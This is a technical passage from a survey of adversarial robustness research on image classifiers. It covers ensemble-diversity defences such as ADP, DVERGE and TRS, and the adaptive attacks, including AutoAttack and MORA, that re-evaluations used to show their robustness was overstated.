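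*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (Pang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) introduces adaptive diversity promoting (ADP), a method that encourages ensemble members to disagree about the wrong classes. For each training image, ADP removes the true class from every member's list of probabilities and scales the rest to a vector of length 1. These vectors form the columns of a matrix U, and the diversity is D = det(UᵀU), the squared volume that the columns span. For two members, D is 1 minus the squared cosine between their vectors. It is 0 if they divide their remaining probability among the wrong classes in the same proportions, and 1 if they put it on entirely different classes.

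Training minimises

J₁ + … + J_K − α · H(p̄) − β · log D

where Jₖ is the cross-entropy loss of member k, p̄ is the ensemble's averaged prediction and H is its entropy, which is higher when the prediction is less certain. The diversity term can't work without the entropy term. Cross-entropy pushes the leftover probability towards zero, and D ignores its total size because of the scaling. Pang and colleagues prove that with α = 0 the best solution is for every member to give the true class a probability of 1, whatever the value of β.

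With both terms, the best probability q for the true class among L classes satisfies

1/q = (α/K) · log[ q(L − 1) / (1 − q) ]

The paper used α = 2 and β = 0.5. With three members and ten classes, each member should then give the correct class a probability of q ≈ 0.59 and divide the rest evenly among three wrong classes of its own, at about 0.14 each. The division can differ from one image to the next, which is why the method is called adaptive. The result assumes networks that can produce any output, so real networks only approximate it.

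The ADP loss contains no input gradients. Members that assign different probabilities to the wrong classes are different functions of the input, so their gradients may differ too. But even if two members favour different wrong classes, moving the input in a single direction can lower the probability that both assign to the true class.

In their experiments with three ResNet-20 networks, the method reduced the ensemble's error on unperturbed CIFAR-10 images slightly, from 6.78 to 6.56 per cent, although each member made more errors on its own. Training took only about 10 per cent longer. These are the robust accuracies under white-box attacks of ten steps, where PGD is I-FGSM from a random starting point:

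| Dataset and attack | Ordinary training | Entropy term only | ADP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, I-FGSM, ε = 0.15 | 12.2% | 69.5% | 73.6% |
| MNIST, PGD, ε = 0.15 | 6.3% | 36.2% | 41.0% |
| CIFAR-10, I-FGSM, ε = 0.02 | 6.1% | 28.2% | 31.0% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD, ε = 0.02 | 6.6% | 26.8% | 30.4% |

Most of the gain comes from the entropy term, which acts much like label smoothing, a common way to train a network to be less certain of its answers. Pang and colleagues found that this term alone also made the members more diverse, because it constrains only the average of their leftover probabilities. The experiment therefore can't fully separate the effect of diversity from that of smoothing.

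A test with five members also suggests that smoothing matters. Under I-FGSM with ε = 0.01, ADP raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 31.6 to 41.8 per cent with five members and from 18.5 to 46.6 per cent with three. With α still at 2, the formula gives q ≈ 0.75 for five members, so the larger ensemble had less smoothing, and its gain was also smaller. On CIFAR-100, ADP raised accuracy under the same attack only from 10.1 to 14.8 per cent. Pang and colleagues attribute this small gain to dividing the leftover probability among 99 wrong classes, which gives each class a very small share.

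Ten steps may also be too few to find the most harmful perturbation, so these accuracies could be too high.

### Diversity training: penalising the cosines

Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, act on the gradients directly. They add a penalty to the members' average cross-entropy loss:

(J₁ + … + J_K)/K + λ · log Σ exp(cos(gₐ, g_b))

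The sum runs over all pairs of members, g is a member's input gradient, and λ is 0.5. Kariyappa and Qureshi wanted to lower the largest cosine between any pair's gradients, but a maximum is hard to minimise by gradient descent because it depends on only one pair at a time. They therefore used the logarithm of the sum as a smooth substitute.

The penalty is a loose substitute for the largest cosine, because cosines vary only between −1 and 1. If three pairs of gradients have cosines of 0.8, 0 and 0, the penalty's derivatives with respect to them are 0.53, 0.24 and 0.24. Training therefore puts only about twice as much pressure on the largest cosine as on each of the others, and one pair can remain similar while the penalty is fairly low.

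The method also requires a change to the networks. Most use the ReLU function, which outputs zero for every negative input and so has a slope of zero there. This makes many entries of the input gradient zero, which leaves the training algorithm too little information from the penalty to adjust the weights. Kariyappa and Qureshi instead used leaky ReLU, which keeps a small slope for negative inputs. They also trained on noisy copies of the images to lower the cosines around each image as well as at the image itself.

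They measured accuracy only against outside surrogates. The attacker knew the training data and the architecture, and trained a separate ensemble of five networks. For ensembles of five ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10, MI-FGSM gave these results:

| Training | Clean images | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.9% | 10.2% | 6.3% |
| Diversity training | 84.0% | 50.0% | 11.7% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 87.9% | 66.5% | 30.5% |
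| Both | 84.7% | 74.1% | 47.4% |

Diversity training helped considerably at the smaller budget, but ensemble adversarial training protected better and reduced clean accuracy less. Combining the two methods gave the most robustness. Kariyappa and Qureshi also applied Tramèr and colleagues' test for orthogonal adversarial directions and found fewer of them in the diversified ensemble than in the ordinary one.

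### How far apart can the gradients be?

Two gradients can point in opposite directions, but three can't all oppose one another. Scale the gradients of K members to length 1 and call them u₁ to u_K. If c̄ is their average pairwise cosine, the squared length of their sum is

‖u₁ + … + u_K‖² = K + K(K − 1)c̄

because each vector contributes 1 and each of the K(K − 1) ordered pairs contributes its cosine. A squared length can't be negative, so

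c̄ ≥ −1/(K − 1)

The lowest possible average cosine similarity between pairs of members' gradients is −1 for two members, −0.5 for three, −0.25 for five and −0.14 for eight. In larger ensembles, the average cannot fall far below 0, the value for orthogonal gradients.

If every pair of gradients in an ensemble of K members has the same cosine similarity c, a step along the sum of the normalized gradients has a cosine of √((1 + (K − 1)c)/K) with each one. For three members, this is 0.58 when the gradients are orthogonal, 0.41 when c is −0.25 and 0 when c reaches its minimum of −0.5. At that minimum, no small step can raise all three losses to first order. But an attacker doesn't have to fool all three members. A step against the third member's gradient has a cosine of 0.5 with each of the other two. If that step makes both give the same wrong class a probability of 0.99, the average probability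 for that class is at least 0.66, so the ensemble predicts it however confident the third member is.

By a rough calculation, orthogonal gradients provide little protection on CIFAR-10. A sign perturbation with ε = 8/255 has an L2 length of 1.74. If the entries of the averaged gradient are roughly normally distributed, the perturbation's cosine with that gradient is 0.80, so its length along the gradient is 1.39. In an ensemble of K members, dividing this length by √K gives the equivalent step along each member's own gradient, which is 0.80 for three members and 0.49 for eight. In Ilyas and colleagues' experiments, perturbations with an L2 length of at most 0.25 were enough to reduce an ordinary network's accuracy to 4.5 per cent. By this estimate, a defender would need about 30 members with orthogonal gradients to reduce the step to 0.25. The estimate assumes nearly linear losses, but it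 suggests that a diversified ensemble needs another source of robustness to withstand white-box attacks.

### DVERGE: relying on different fragile features

Yang and colleagues' method, also called DVERGE, tries to separate the fragile features on which the members rely. It starts from two training images, such as a cat x_s and a ship x. For a member j, it looks for an image z that minimises

‖fⱼ(z) − fⱼ(x)‖²  with every pixel of z within ε of x_s

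where fⱼ is the output of one of the member's hidden layers. The result x′ⱼ still looks like the cat, but in that layer member j responds to it much as it does to the ship. The perturbation therefore contains features that member j associates with ships and people barely notice.

The other members then learn to call this image a cat. The loss for member i is

J_i(x, y) + α · Σ J_i(x′ⱼ, y_s)

where the sum runs over all other members j, y is the true class of x and y_s the true class of x_s. *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense* (2023) calls the second term "adversarial vulnerability diversity". In practice, Yang and colleagues drop the first term, because x′ⱼ is so close to an ordinary image that learning its label also teaches the member to classify ordinary images. They had considered maximising the other members' loss for the answer "ship", but that loss has no upper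 limit and training might never settle.

Ilyas and colleagues trained networks to label perturbed images by the perturbation. DVERGE instead labels them by their visible content, which trains each member to ignore the others' fragile features. The method resembles adversarial training, except that it never trains a member on perturbations computed on that same member. Each member can therefore keep its own fragile features, which help it classify ordinary images.

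Yang and colleagues started with ordinarily trained members and updated each one in turn, choosing a new hidden layer at random for every pass through the data. They compared DVERGE with ADP and diversity training on all three measures of robustness. To test attacks from outside surrogates, they made 30 perturbed versions of each image and counted the image as correct only if the ensemble classified all 30 correctly. The table gives their results for ensembles of three ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10. The column on transfer between members shows the attacker's success rates, and all other figures are accuracies.

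| Training | Clean images | Transfer between members, ε = 0.03 | Ordinary outside surrogates, ε = 0.03 | Outside surrogates with the same defence, ε = 0.03 | White-box, ε = 0.01 | White-box, ε = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.9% | – | 0% | – | 1.1% | 0% |
| ADP | 92.8% | 60–70% | 0% | 1.4% | 9.3% | 0% |
| Diversity training | 88.3% | over 80% for one pair | 39.8% | 13.8% | 9.3% | 0% |
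| DVERGE | 91.3% | 3–6% | 51.0% | 23.8% | 37.4% | 2.2% |

DVERGE did best on every measure of robustness and nearly eliminated transfer between members, but its ensemble was still not robust to white-box attacks. At ε = 0.03, at most 6 per cent of perturbations computed on one member fooled another, but an attack on the whole ensemble left only 2.2 per cent of images correctly classified. A perturbation that fools the ensemble almost always exists within the budget, and an attacker can find it by using all the members.

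Diversity training left two of its three ensemble members very vulnerable to each other's perturbations, as one might expect from a penalty that puts only moderate pressure on the worst pair. The ensemble still resisted attacks from ordinary outside surrogates far better than ADP did, but both ensembles were equally weak against white-box attacks at ε = 0.01.

An ensemble's measured robustness also depends on which surrogate models the attacker uses. DVERGE's accuracy fell from 51.0 to 23.8 per cent when attackers trained their surrogates with the same method as the victim. Two ensembles trained separately by the same method evidently still share gradient directions, even if the members within each share few. Tests with ordinary surrogates therefore overstate the protection against an attacker who knows which defence the victim uses.

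With eight members instead of three, DVERGE's accuracy at ε = 0.03 rose to 65.0 per cent against ordinary surrogates and to 10.7 per cent against white-box attacks. As the ensemble grew, diversity training's accuracy against ordinary surrogates fell from 39.8 to 21.7 per cent. This is consistent with the geometric limit, under which a cosine penalty can push gradients less far apart when there are more members, but there may be other causes. Under white-box attacks with ε = 0.01, diversity training's accuracy rose from 9.3 to 38.8 per cent.

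DVERGE's success comes partly from the robustness of its individual members, as well as from their diversity. Yang and colleagues also trained ensembles that always used the same layer to make the perturbed images. Layers near the output reduced transfer between members more, but layers near the input made each member more robust to white-box attacks, which helped the ensemble more. Using the first of the network's three groups of layers gave 50.7 per cent accuracy against attacks from outside surrogates and 39.3 per cent under white-box attacks with ε = 0.01. Using the last group gave 32.8 and 31.0 per cent. Yang and colleagues were surprised that early layers produced this robustness and did not explain it.

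The researchers who developed DVERGE also couldn't explain why it sometimes left two members vulnerable to the same perturbations. In an ensemble of five trained with a perturbation limit of 0.07, 79 per cent of perturbations computed on the second member fooled the fourth, and 48 per cent of those computed on the fourth fooled the second. They used a limit of 0.05 for their main ensembles of five and eight members.

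### TRS: orthogonal and smooth

The bounds in *TRS* imply that low gradient alignment limits transfer only if the members' losses are also smooth. The paper's training method, also called TRS, therefore penalises both alignment and a lack of smoothness. For two members with gradients g₁ and g₂, the penalty is

λₐ · |cos(g₁, g₂)| + λ_b · max( ‖g₁(x̂)‖₂ + ‖g₂(x̂)‖₂ )

where the maximum runs over points x̂ within a distance δ of the image on every pixel. Training minimises the members' average cross-entropy loss plus the average penalty over all pairs.

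*TRS* penalizes the absolute value of the cosine similarity between members' gradients, which makes orthogonal gradients the ideal. Kariyappa and Qureshi considered opposite gradients ideal for two members, but *TRS* argues that such members would contradict each other, because any small change that makes one more confident of the true class makes the other less confident.

The λ_b term penalises long gradients, because a bound on their length also limits how sharply a typical network's loss can curve. The training algorithm takes several small steps from each image towards a nearby point where the gradients are longest, then shortens them there. Under 50 steps of PGD with ε = 0.01, a version that penalised gradient length only at the image classified 15.7 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 50.5 per cent for TRS and 37.1 per cent for DVERGE. Running the attack on TRS for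 1,000 steps lowered its accuracy only to 50.2 per cent.

An ablation, in which the researchers removed one part of the penalty at a time, gives these white-box accuracies:

| Penalty | CIFAR-10, FGSM, ε = 0.04 | CIFAR-10, PGD, ε = 0.02 | MNIST, PGD, ε = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity only | 35.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Smoothness only | 9.3% | 13.8% | 80.7% |
| Both | 24.9% | 15.1% | 85.1% |

Smoothness provides nearly all the robustness to PGD. Adding the similarity penalty gains 1.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.4 on MNIST. The CIFAR-10 gain is only slightly larger than the variation from repeating the attack with different random starts, which gave results between 14.8 and 15.8 per cent, and variation between training runs could add to that. *TRS* acknowledges that smoothness contributes more but describes both terms as important. TRS is therefore weaker evidence for gradient diversity than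 its overall results suggest, because an ensemble trained only for smoothness does almost as well against iterative attacks.

Against attacks crafted on ordinary surrogate models outside the ensemble, TRS and DVERGE had similar accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.01 (82.3 and 83.3 per cent). TRS was more accurate at larger perturbation budgets, with 65.8 per cent compared with 49.8 at ε = 0.03, and 26.7 per cent compared with 0.8 at ε = 0.07. But it classified only 86.7 per cent of clean images correctly, compared with 91.9 per cent for DVERGE. It also took longer to train, at about 1,290 seconds per pass through CIFAR-10, compared with 350 for DVERGE, 139 for diversity training and 33 for ADP.

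### Combining diversity with adversarial training

Adversarial training tries to remove each network's weaknesses, whereas diversity training lets the members keep weaknesses as long as they differ. Yang and colleagues compared the two approaches, and a combination of both, on ensembles of eight:

| Training | Clean images | Outside surrogates, ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.07 | White-box, ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.03 |
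|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DVERGE | 91.1% | 85.2% | 65.0% | 11.2% | 56.5% | 10.7% |
| Adversarial training | 79.4% | 78.2% | 74.9% | 63.9% | 70.9% | 48.9% |
| Both | 85.0% | 82.8% | 76.8% | 57.9% | 72.3% | 40.8% |

DVERGE alone works best against very small perturbations transferred from ordinary surrogate models outside the ensemble, partly because it classifies more clean images correctly. Adversarial training is far better against white-box attacks and large perturbations. Combining the two gains 5.6 points of clean accuracy over adversarial training alone, but loses 8.1 points under white-box attacks with ε = 0.03. Yang and colleagues attribute this trade-off to the networks' limited capacity, since capacity used to learn varied fragile features is not available for robust ones. DVERGE's loss has one term for every other member of the ensemble, so it outweighs the adversarial loss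 when there are many members.

ADP also improved on adversarial training in Pang and colleagues' tests. With ε = 0.02, it raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 27.8 to 34.0 per cent under I-FGSM and from 32.8 to 36.2 per cent under PGD. Both attacks again used only ten steps.

The gain on CIFAR-10 was smaller for TRS. Among images that the ensemble classified correctly before the attack, adding TRS to adversarial training raised accuracy under PGD from 88.4 to 90.7 per cent at ε = 0.01, but only from 76.1 to 76.6 per cent at ε = 0.02. Accuracy under FGSM with ε = 0.04 fell from 60.0 to 58.0 per cent, although *TRS* reports a consistent improvement.

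## Which attacks succeed against diversified ensembles?

Between 2017 and 2024, several groups tested ensemble defences with longer or better-suited attacks than the defences' designers had used, and most of the reported robustness disappeared. This is partly because a white-box attacker only needs a direction that changes the combined decision, rather than one that harms every member, and such a direction exists even when the members' gradients differ as much as they can.

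### Defeating two members out of three

Three members' gradients are furthest apart at 120 degrees to one another, for example:

u₁ = (1, 0),  u₂ = (−0.5, 0.87),  u₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Suppose the loss gradients of three ensemble members are unit vectors u₁, u₂ and u₃, spaced 120° apart so that they add up to zero. A step along u₁ + u₂, which equals −u₃, lowers the third member's loss but raises the other two at half the full rate. Those two can outvote the third however confident it becomes, so an attack on the majority vote needs a step only twice as long as the one that fools a single member.

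Other ways of combining the answers give the third member more influence. Suppose that there are two classes and that each member's logit for the true class is 2 higher than its logit for the other, which corresponds to a probability of 0.88. Suppose also that a step of length 1 along a member's gradient lowers this margin by 1. A step along u₁ + u₂ then changes the decision at these lengths:

| How the ensemble decides | Step needed |
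|---|---|
| One member alone, attacked along its own gradient | 2 |
| Majority vote of three | 4 |
| Averaged probabilities | 6.2 |
| Averaged logits | No step is long enough |

When the ensemble averages probabilities, the first two members must assign a fairly high probability to the wrong class to outweigh the third, whose probability for the true class can't exceed 1. When it averages logits, which have no upper limit, the third member's margin rises as fast as the other two margins fall combined, so the average margin stays at 2.

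In a larger ensemble with an odd number K of members, the attacker needs (K + 1)/2 votes. If the gradients are spread as far apart as possible, the best direction for fooling a bare majority has a cosine of 1/√(K + 1) with each of that majority's gradients. The step must then be √(K + 1) times as long as for one member, or 2 times as long for three members, 2.4 for five and 3.2 for nine. If the gradients are orthogonal, the 1/√K rule applied to the majority alone gives 1.4, 1.7 and 2.2. Spreading the gradients as far apart as possible therefore makes the attacker's step only 1.4 times as long as it would be with orthogonal gradients.

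This first-order analysis treats every margin as a linear function of the input. It shows that a harmful direction can exist where the average gradient is zero, but only experiments can show whether an attack finds that direction on real networks.

### Combining weak defences

The first re-evaluation, *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017), tested whether an ensemble of weak defences makes a strong one. It examined two recently proposed ensembles whose components were meant to complement each other, and a third that combined three independent defences. Adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence, succeeded with low distortion against every component and every combination.

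Defenders went on to try larger and more varied ensembles. *ATHENA* (2020) trains each member on images altered by a different transformation and combines the members' outputs, for example by majority vote. It argues for large ensembles because each transformation works against only some attacks, so two or three are unlikely to cover every attack, but many different ones may. This argument assumes that the attacker picks one attack from a list without knowing the ensemble. An adaptive attacker can optimise against all the members together. *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020) tested transformation-based ensembles with adaptive attacks and found them less robust than expected.

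These ensembles rely on differences between their members' inputs, so He and colleagues' result doesn't settle whether members trained specifically to differ would do better.

### How ADP fell from 48 per cent to zero

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) took up that question in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, a study of thirteen defences from leading conferences. (Tramèr was also first author of the 2017 paper that counted shared adversarial directions, but with a different team.) One of the thirteen was ADP, which trains its members to disagree about the wrong classes.

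Before running any attack, they checked the published results for problems. ADP appeared more robust than an adversarially trained ensemble, at 30.4 against 27.8 per cent for ε = 0.02, which they thought unlikely for a defence that never trains on perturbed images. Those two figures come from different attacks, and under PGD alone ADP was less robust. They also found it odd that PGD, which uses a random start, tended to be less effective than I-FGSM.

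Both attacks had taken ten steps of ε/10, which can move a pixel by at most ε. I-FGSM starts at the original value, so it can just reach the edge of the budget. PGD is handicapped because it starts each pixel at a random offset between −ε and ε, and a pixel that starts on the wrong side of its original value can't reach the opposite edge. Even if the gradient's sign never changed, the average pixel would end at 0.75ε in the harmful direction.

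Tramèr and colleagues took the released ensemble of ResNet-20 networks, for which the reported accuracy at ε = 0.01 was 48.4 per cent, and strengthened the attack one change at a time:

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD, ten steps of ε/10 | 48% |
| Steps three times as long | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image from different random starts | 7% |
| Brendel and Bethge's attack added | 5% |
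| That attack repeated on the remaining images | 0% |

The larger step size accounts for nearly half of the drop, and using more steps accounts for another third. So the main fault in the original test was that the attacks stopped before they converged. Going beyond 250 steps made no further difference.

The last few images needed a different kind of attack. Brendel and Bethge's method starts from an image far outside the budget that the ensemble already misclassifies, then moves along the boundary between right and wrong answers towards the original image. Here the starting images came from PGD with a budget of 0.15. Adversarial images existed within the smaller budget, but the gradient near the original image evidently did little to guide PGD to them.

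The original test included many attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues point out that three of them, I-FGSM, PGD and MI-FGSM, are so similar that when one fails the others probably will too. In a separate comparison of ensemble defences in *TRS*, ADP correctly classified 58.8 per cent of CIFAR-10 images under FGSM with ε = 0.02, but only 0.1 per cent under PGD with 50 steps.

Tramèr and colleagues contacted the designers of all thirteen defences before publishing and offered them code or adversarial images. The designers of twelve defences acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth never replied. The attackers argued that a defence needs a strong adaptive test before anyone can call it robust, but they did not claim that the underlying ideas were worthless.

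### AutoAttack

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a standard test that runs four attacks with fixed settings, so researchers don't have to tune an attack by hand for every new defence. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

Two of the four are versions of PGD that choose their own step size. They start with steps of 2ε, long enough to carry a pixel across its whole range at once. At set checkpoints they halve the step if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, and then continue from the best image so far. One version maximises cross-entropy. The other uses the difference of logits ratio:

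DLR = −(z_y − z_other) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z_y is the true class's logit, z_other is the largest logit of any other class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits overall. Multiplying all logits by 1,000 changes neither the classifier's decisions nor this ratio, but it can make the cross-entropy gradient round to zero, which is a simple form of gradient masking.

The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses a decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It makes random changes and keeps those that help, using up to 5,000 queries per image. The white-box attacks take 100 steps per run, and two of them target each of nine wrong classes in turn.

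For ADP with a budget of 0.02, Croce and Hein obtained these robust accuracies on the full CIFAR-10 test set:

| | ADP | ADP with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 93.44% | 91.22% |
| Originally reported | 30.4% | 34.0% |
| PGD with adaptive steps, cross-entropy | 0.18% | 5.02% |
| PGD with adaptive steps, DLR | 0.01% | 1.74% |
| FAB | 0.06% | 2.45% |
| Square Attack | 88.55% | 29.52% |
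| All four together | 0.00% | 1.02% |

Cross-entropy with better steps was almost enough by itself to defeat plain ADP. This attack would have failed if the gradients had been useless, so gradient masking can explain little of the original 30.4 per cent.

The second column is more surprising, because adversarial training usually remains effective in such tests. In the same study, a single adversarially trained ResNet-20 from another research group kept 35.0 per cent at 8/255, a budget more than 50 per cent larger. Tramèr and colleagues describe a pattern that may apply here. Adversarial training works only if the attack used during training finds harmful perturbations, so a defence that weakens this attack can make the combination less robust than adversarial training alone.

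Other defenses had the same problem as ADP. Croce and Hein tested 49 deterministic models and measured lower robust accuracy than published for all but one. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight.

### Combination rules that hide the gradient

Tramèr and colleagues also attacked two ensembles that don't simply average their members' probabilities. The first assigns each class a code word of zeros and ones. Each network learns to predict some of the bits, and the ensemble returns the class whose code word is closest to the predictions. Its designers had reported almost 40 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale.

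The ensemble's 40 per cent accuracy at a budget of 0.5 can't be true robustness, because an attacker with that budget can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The ensemble must give that grey image a single class, which is right for only a tenth of the test images. The attack must therefore have failed, although the designers had read the falling accuracy as evidence against gradient masking.

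The ensemble's code passed each output through a sigmoid function, took a logarithm and applied softmax, and the attack's loss then took another logarithm. Rounding errors in these steps ruined the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues removed the sigmoid and the first logarithm, and attacked the difference between logits. This reduced accuracy at ε = 0.031 from the reported 57 per cent to less than 20. Accuracy fell below 5 per cent when they targeted each of the nine wrong classes, with five random starts per class, and counted any success along the way.

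The second ensemble, EMPIR, takes a majority vote among three networks with different numerical precision. One uses full precision, and the other two use 2-bit activations, with 4-bit weights in one and 2-bit weights in the other. The vote has no useful gradient because small changes in a network's confidence don't change the result. Tramèr and colleagues therefore averaged the three networks' probabilities and ran 100 steps of PGD on the average.

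The attackers knew that this loss didn't quite match the ensemble's decision, because fooling two of the three networks is enough and the average also counts progress on the third. The attack still reduced EMPIR's accuracy to 1.5 per cent at ε = 0.031, whereas the designers had reported 13.5 per cent at ε = 0.1, a budget about three times as large. The mismatch did little to weaken the attack here, but it can matter a great deal when the members are diversified.

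### Attackers without the weights

A defence that does better against white-box attacks than against transfer attacks is suspect, because gradient masking doesn't stop an attacker who uses a surrogate. Yang and colleagues found this pattern in ADP while testing it against DVERGE. With eight members and ε = 0.02, ADP classified 4.9 per cent of images correctly under white-box attack but only 0.4 per cent under transfer. A white-box attacker could have used the transferred images too, so 0.4 per cent is the better estimate of ADP's white-box accuracy. The 4.5-point gap also suggests that ADP masks its gradients to some extent.

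Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, asked whether defences that fail against white-box attacks still help against attackers who don't have the model's weights. Their attacker has between 1 and 100 per cent of the training images and, as in Papernot and colleagues' substitute attack, trains a surrogate on the defended model's outputs, so the surrogate is fitted to the defence.

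Mahmood and colleagues tested nine defences, including ADP and the ensemble with code words, on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. Even when the defences' weights were secret, seven of the nine improved on an undefended network by less than 25 percentage points, which they call marginal.

### MORA: changing the weight of each member

By 2022 researchers had strong general attacks, but these treated an ensemble as a single network. In *MORA*, Yu, Gao and Xu (2022) argued that this makes diversified ensembles look more robust than they are, for two reasons. Softmax can flatten each member's gradient before the ensemble averages the probabilities, and when members are trained to have different gradients, those gradients partly cancel in the average. The three gradients at 120 degrees are the extreme case of this cancellation.

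MORA, short for model-reweighing attack, keeps two sets of logits. One is the ensemble's combined output, and the other is a weighted sum of the members' logits. The weight of a member is the rate at which the ensemble's lead for the true class shrinks when that member's lead shrinks. For an ensemble of K members that averages probabilities, the weight is

w = q(1 + p − q) / K  if the member is still right, and 0 if the attack has fooled it

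where p is the member's probability for the true class and q its highest probability for any other. Leaving out the division by K, a member with p = 0.6 and q = 0.4 gets a weight of 0.48. A member with p = 0.9 and q = 0.1 gets 0.18, and one with p = 0.999 and q = 0.001 gets 0.002. The attack thus concentrates on members it can soon fool.

With two classes, MORA's formula for members that are still right gives the same factor that an ordinary attack on the averaged probabilities applies automatically. The two attacks differ on members that have already been fooled. If p drops to 0.4 and q rises to 0.6, the ordinary factor is still 0.48, so the ordinary attack gives a member it has just fooled as much weight as one it is about to fool. MORA sets the fooled member's weight to zero and shifts to the members that are still right.

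The attack then divides each set of logits by the true class's lead, which prevents the loss from flattening, and maximises the cross-entropy of a mixture of the two. The step size shrinks from 2ε to almost nothing, and momentum smooths the steps. On three ensembles, MORA did better in 7, 10 and 31 steps than every rival attack did in 500. A version without the changing weights was faster at first but made little progress after about ten steps, which is good evidence that changing the weights helps.

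Yu and colleagues attacked ensembles of ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.01. They used the published versions of ADP, diversity training and DVERGE, but had to train TRS themselves. The table gives robust accuracies for ensembles that average their members' probabilities. PGD ran for 500 steps in total, split among five random starts. The MORA column gives results for the version that also targets each wrong class.

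| Ensemble | Members | Earlier test | PGD | AutoAttack | MORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 3 | 29.1% | 6.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| ADP | 8 | 20.2% | 9.2% | 3.9% | 1.3% |
| Diversity training | 3 | 19.5% | 8.1% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| Diversity training | 8 | 56.3% | 53.4% | 37.5% | 27.4% |
| DVERGE | 3 | 47.4% | 44.5% | 30.6% | 25.3% |
| DVERGE | 8 | 59.6% | 59.1% | 56.7% | 55.6% |
| TRS, retrained | 3 | 19.7% | 14.0% | 8.5% | 7.6% |
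| TRS, retrained | 8 | 23.6% | 18.0% | 16.5% | 15.6% |

A longer PGD attack removes most of the apparent robustness of ADP with three members, as Tramèr and colleagues also found. Longer PGD barely affects diversity training with eight members, but MORA halves its accuracy. The problem in this case is the gradient that PGD follows, not the number of steps. Possible causes are cancellation, flattened probabilities and differences in the size of the members' gradients, since a confident member may contribute hundreds of times less than an uncertain one. The table doesn't show which of these causes are responsible.

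DVERGE shows the same weakness with three members, but with eight its accuracy falls by only 4 points. Yang and colleagues had measured 56.5 per cent accuracy for eight members at this budget, within a point of MORA's result, so their evaluation of the larger ensemble was sound. Their figure of 37.4 per cent for three members, however, was 12 points too high.

The TRS figures are weak evidence about the original defence. The retrained three-member ensemble classified only 70.0 per cent of clean images correctly, compared with 86.7 per cent in *TRS*, and its robust accuracy was under 20 per cent even before MORA was applied. *TRS* had reported 50.2 per cent at the same budget after 1,000 steps of PGD. Either the defence is hard to reproduce or the retraining went wrong, so the original figure still lacks an independent test.

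A budget of 0.01 is less than a third of the 8/255 that researchers commonly use on CIFAR-10. Yu and colleagues report that most of the ensemble defences had an accuracy of zero or close to it at a budget of 0.02 on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 on CIFAR-100.

### Votes, probabilities or logits?

Yu and colleagues also changed how each ensemble combines its members' answers, without retraining the members. These are the accuracies under MORA, again at ε = 0.01:

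| Ensemble | Members | Majority vote | Averaged probabilities | Averaged logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DVERGE | 3 | 22.9% | 25.3% | 36.8% |
| DVERGE | 5 | 34.5% | 39.5% | 49.6% |
| DVERGE | 8 | 46.1% | 55.6% | 60.5% |
| Diversity training | 8 | 20.2% | 27.4% | 30.7% |
| ADP | 8 | 1.7% | 1.3% | 1.9% |

The three rules rank in the same order for DVERGE and diversity training as in the example of three gradients at 120 degrees. Averaging logits adds more than 11 points on the smallest DVERGE ensemble and requires no extra computation.

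Majority voting had looked like one of the strongest rules for combining members' outputs, but it was the weakest in most cases. ADP with three members kept 41.6 per cent accuracy under a conventional attack on its votes, but 0.3 per cent under MORA. Yu and colleagues found this surprising because an attacker must fool about half of the members to change the result of a vote, whereas fooling three out of eight was often enough with averaged probabilities, and two out of eight with averaged logits. But how hard the members are to fool matters more than how many must be fooled. A vote ignores how confident the remaining members are, while an average of logits counts them in proportion to their confidence.

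Averaging logits also made the ensembles easier to evaluate, because the ordinary gradient guides an attack better when the members' outputs are averaged without a softmax. For DVERGE with three members, the conventional attack overestimated accuracy by 1.5 points with logits, 16 with votes and 22 with probabilities.

A defender can also pick one member at random for each image, so that the attacker doesn't know which network will classify it. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) built such ensembles from three members trained with ADP, DVERGE or TRS. None of the members was robust on its own, though perturbations computed on one often failed on another. If a perturbation fools two of three equally likely members, the ensemble is wrong two times out of three, so the attacker again benefits from leaving one member out. ARC, an attack devised for randomised ensembles,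 did better than AutoAttack's adaptive-step PGD against all three kinds of ensemble, by a large margin for DVERGE and TRS.

### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

"Ensemble everything everywhere", a 2024 defence, builds an ensemble within a single network. It combines predictions from several layers of the network and from copies of the image at several resolutions. The paper reported high robustness against AutoAttack.

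The "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" defense also came with evidence that earlier ensembles lacked. Large perturbations computed on the network looked to people like the class the attack was targeting. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) explains why this seemed convincing. Meaningful perturbations suggest that the attack can follow the gradients, so gradient masking should not be a problem, and that the network relies on features people can see, as adversarially trained networks do.

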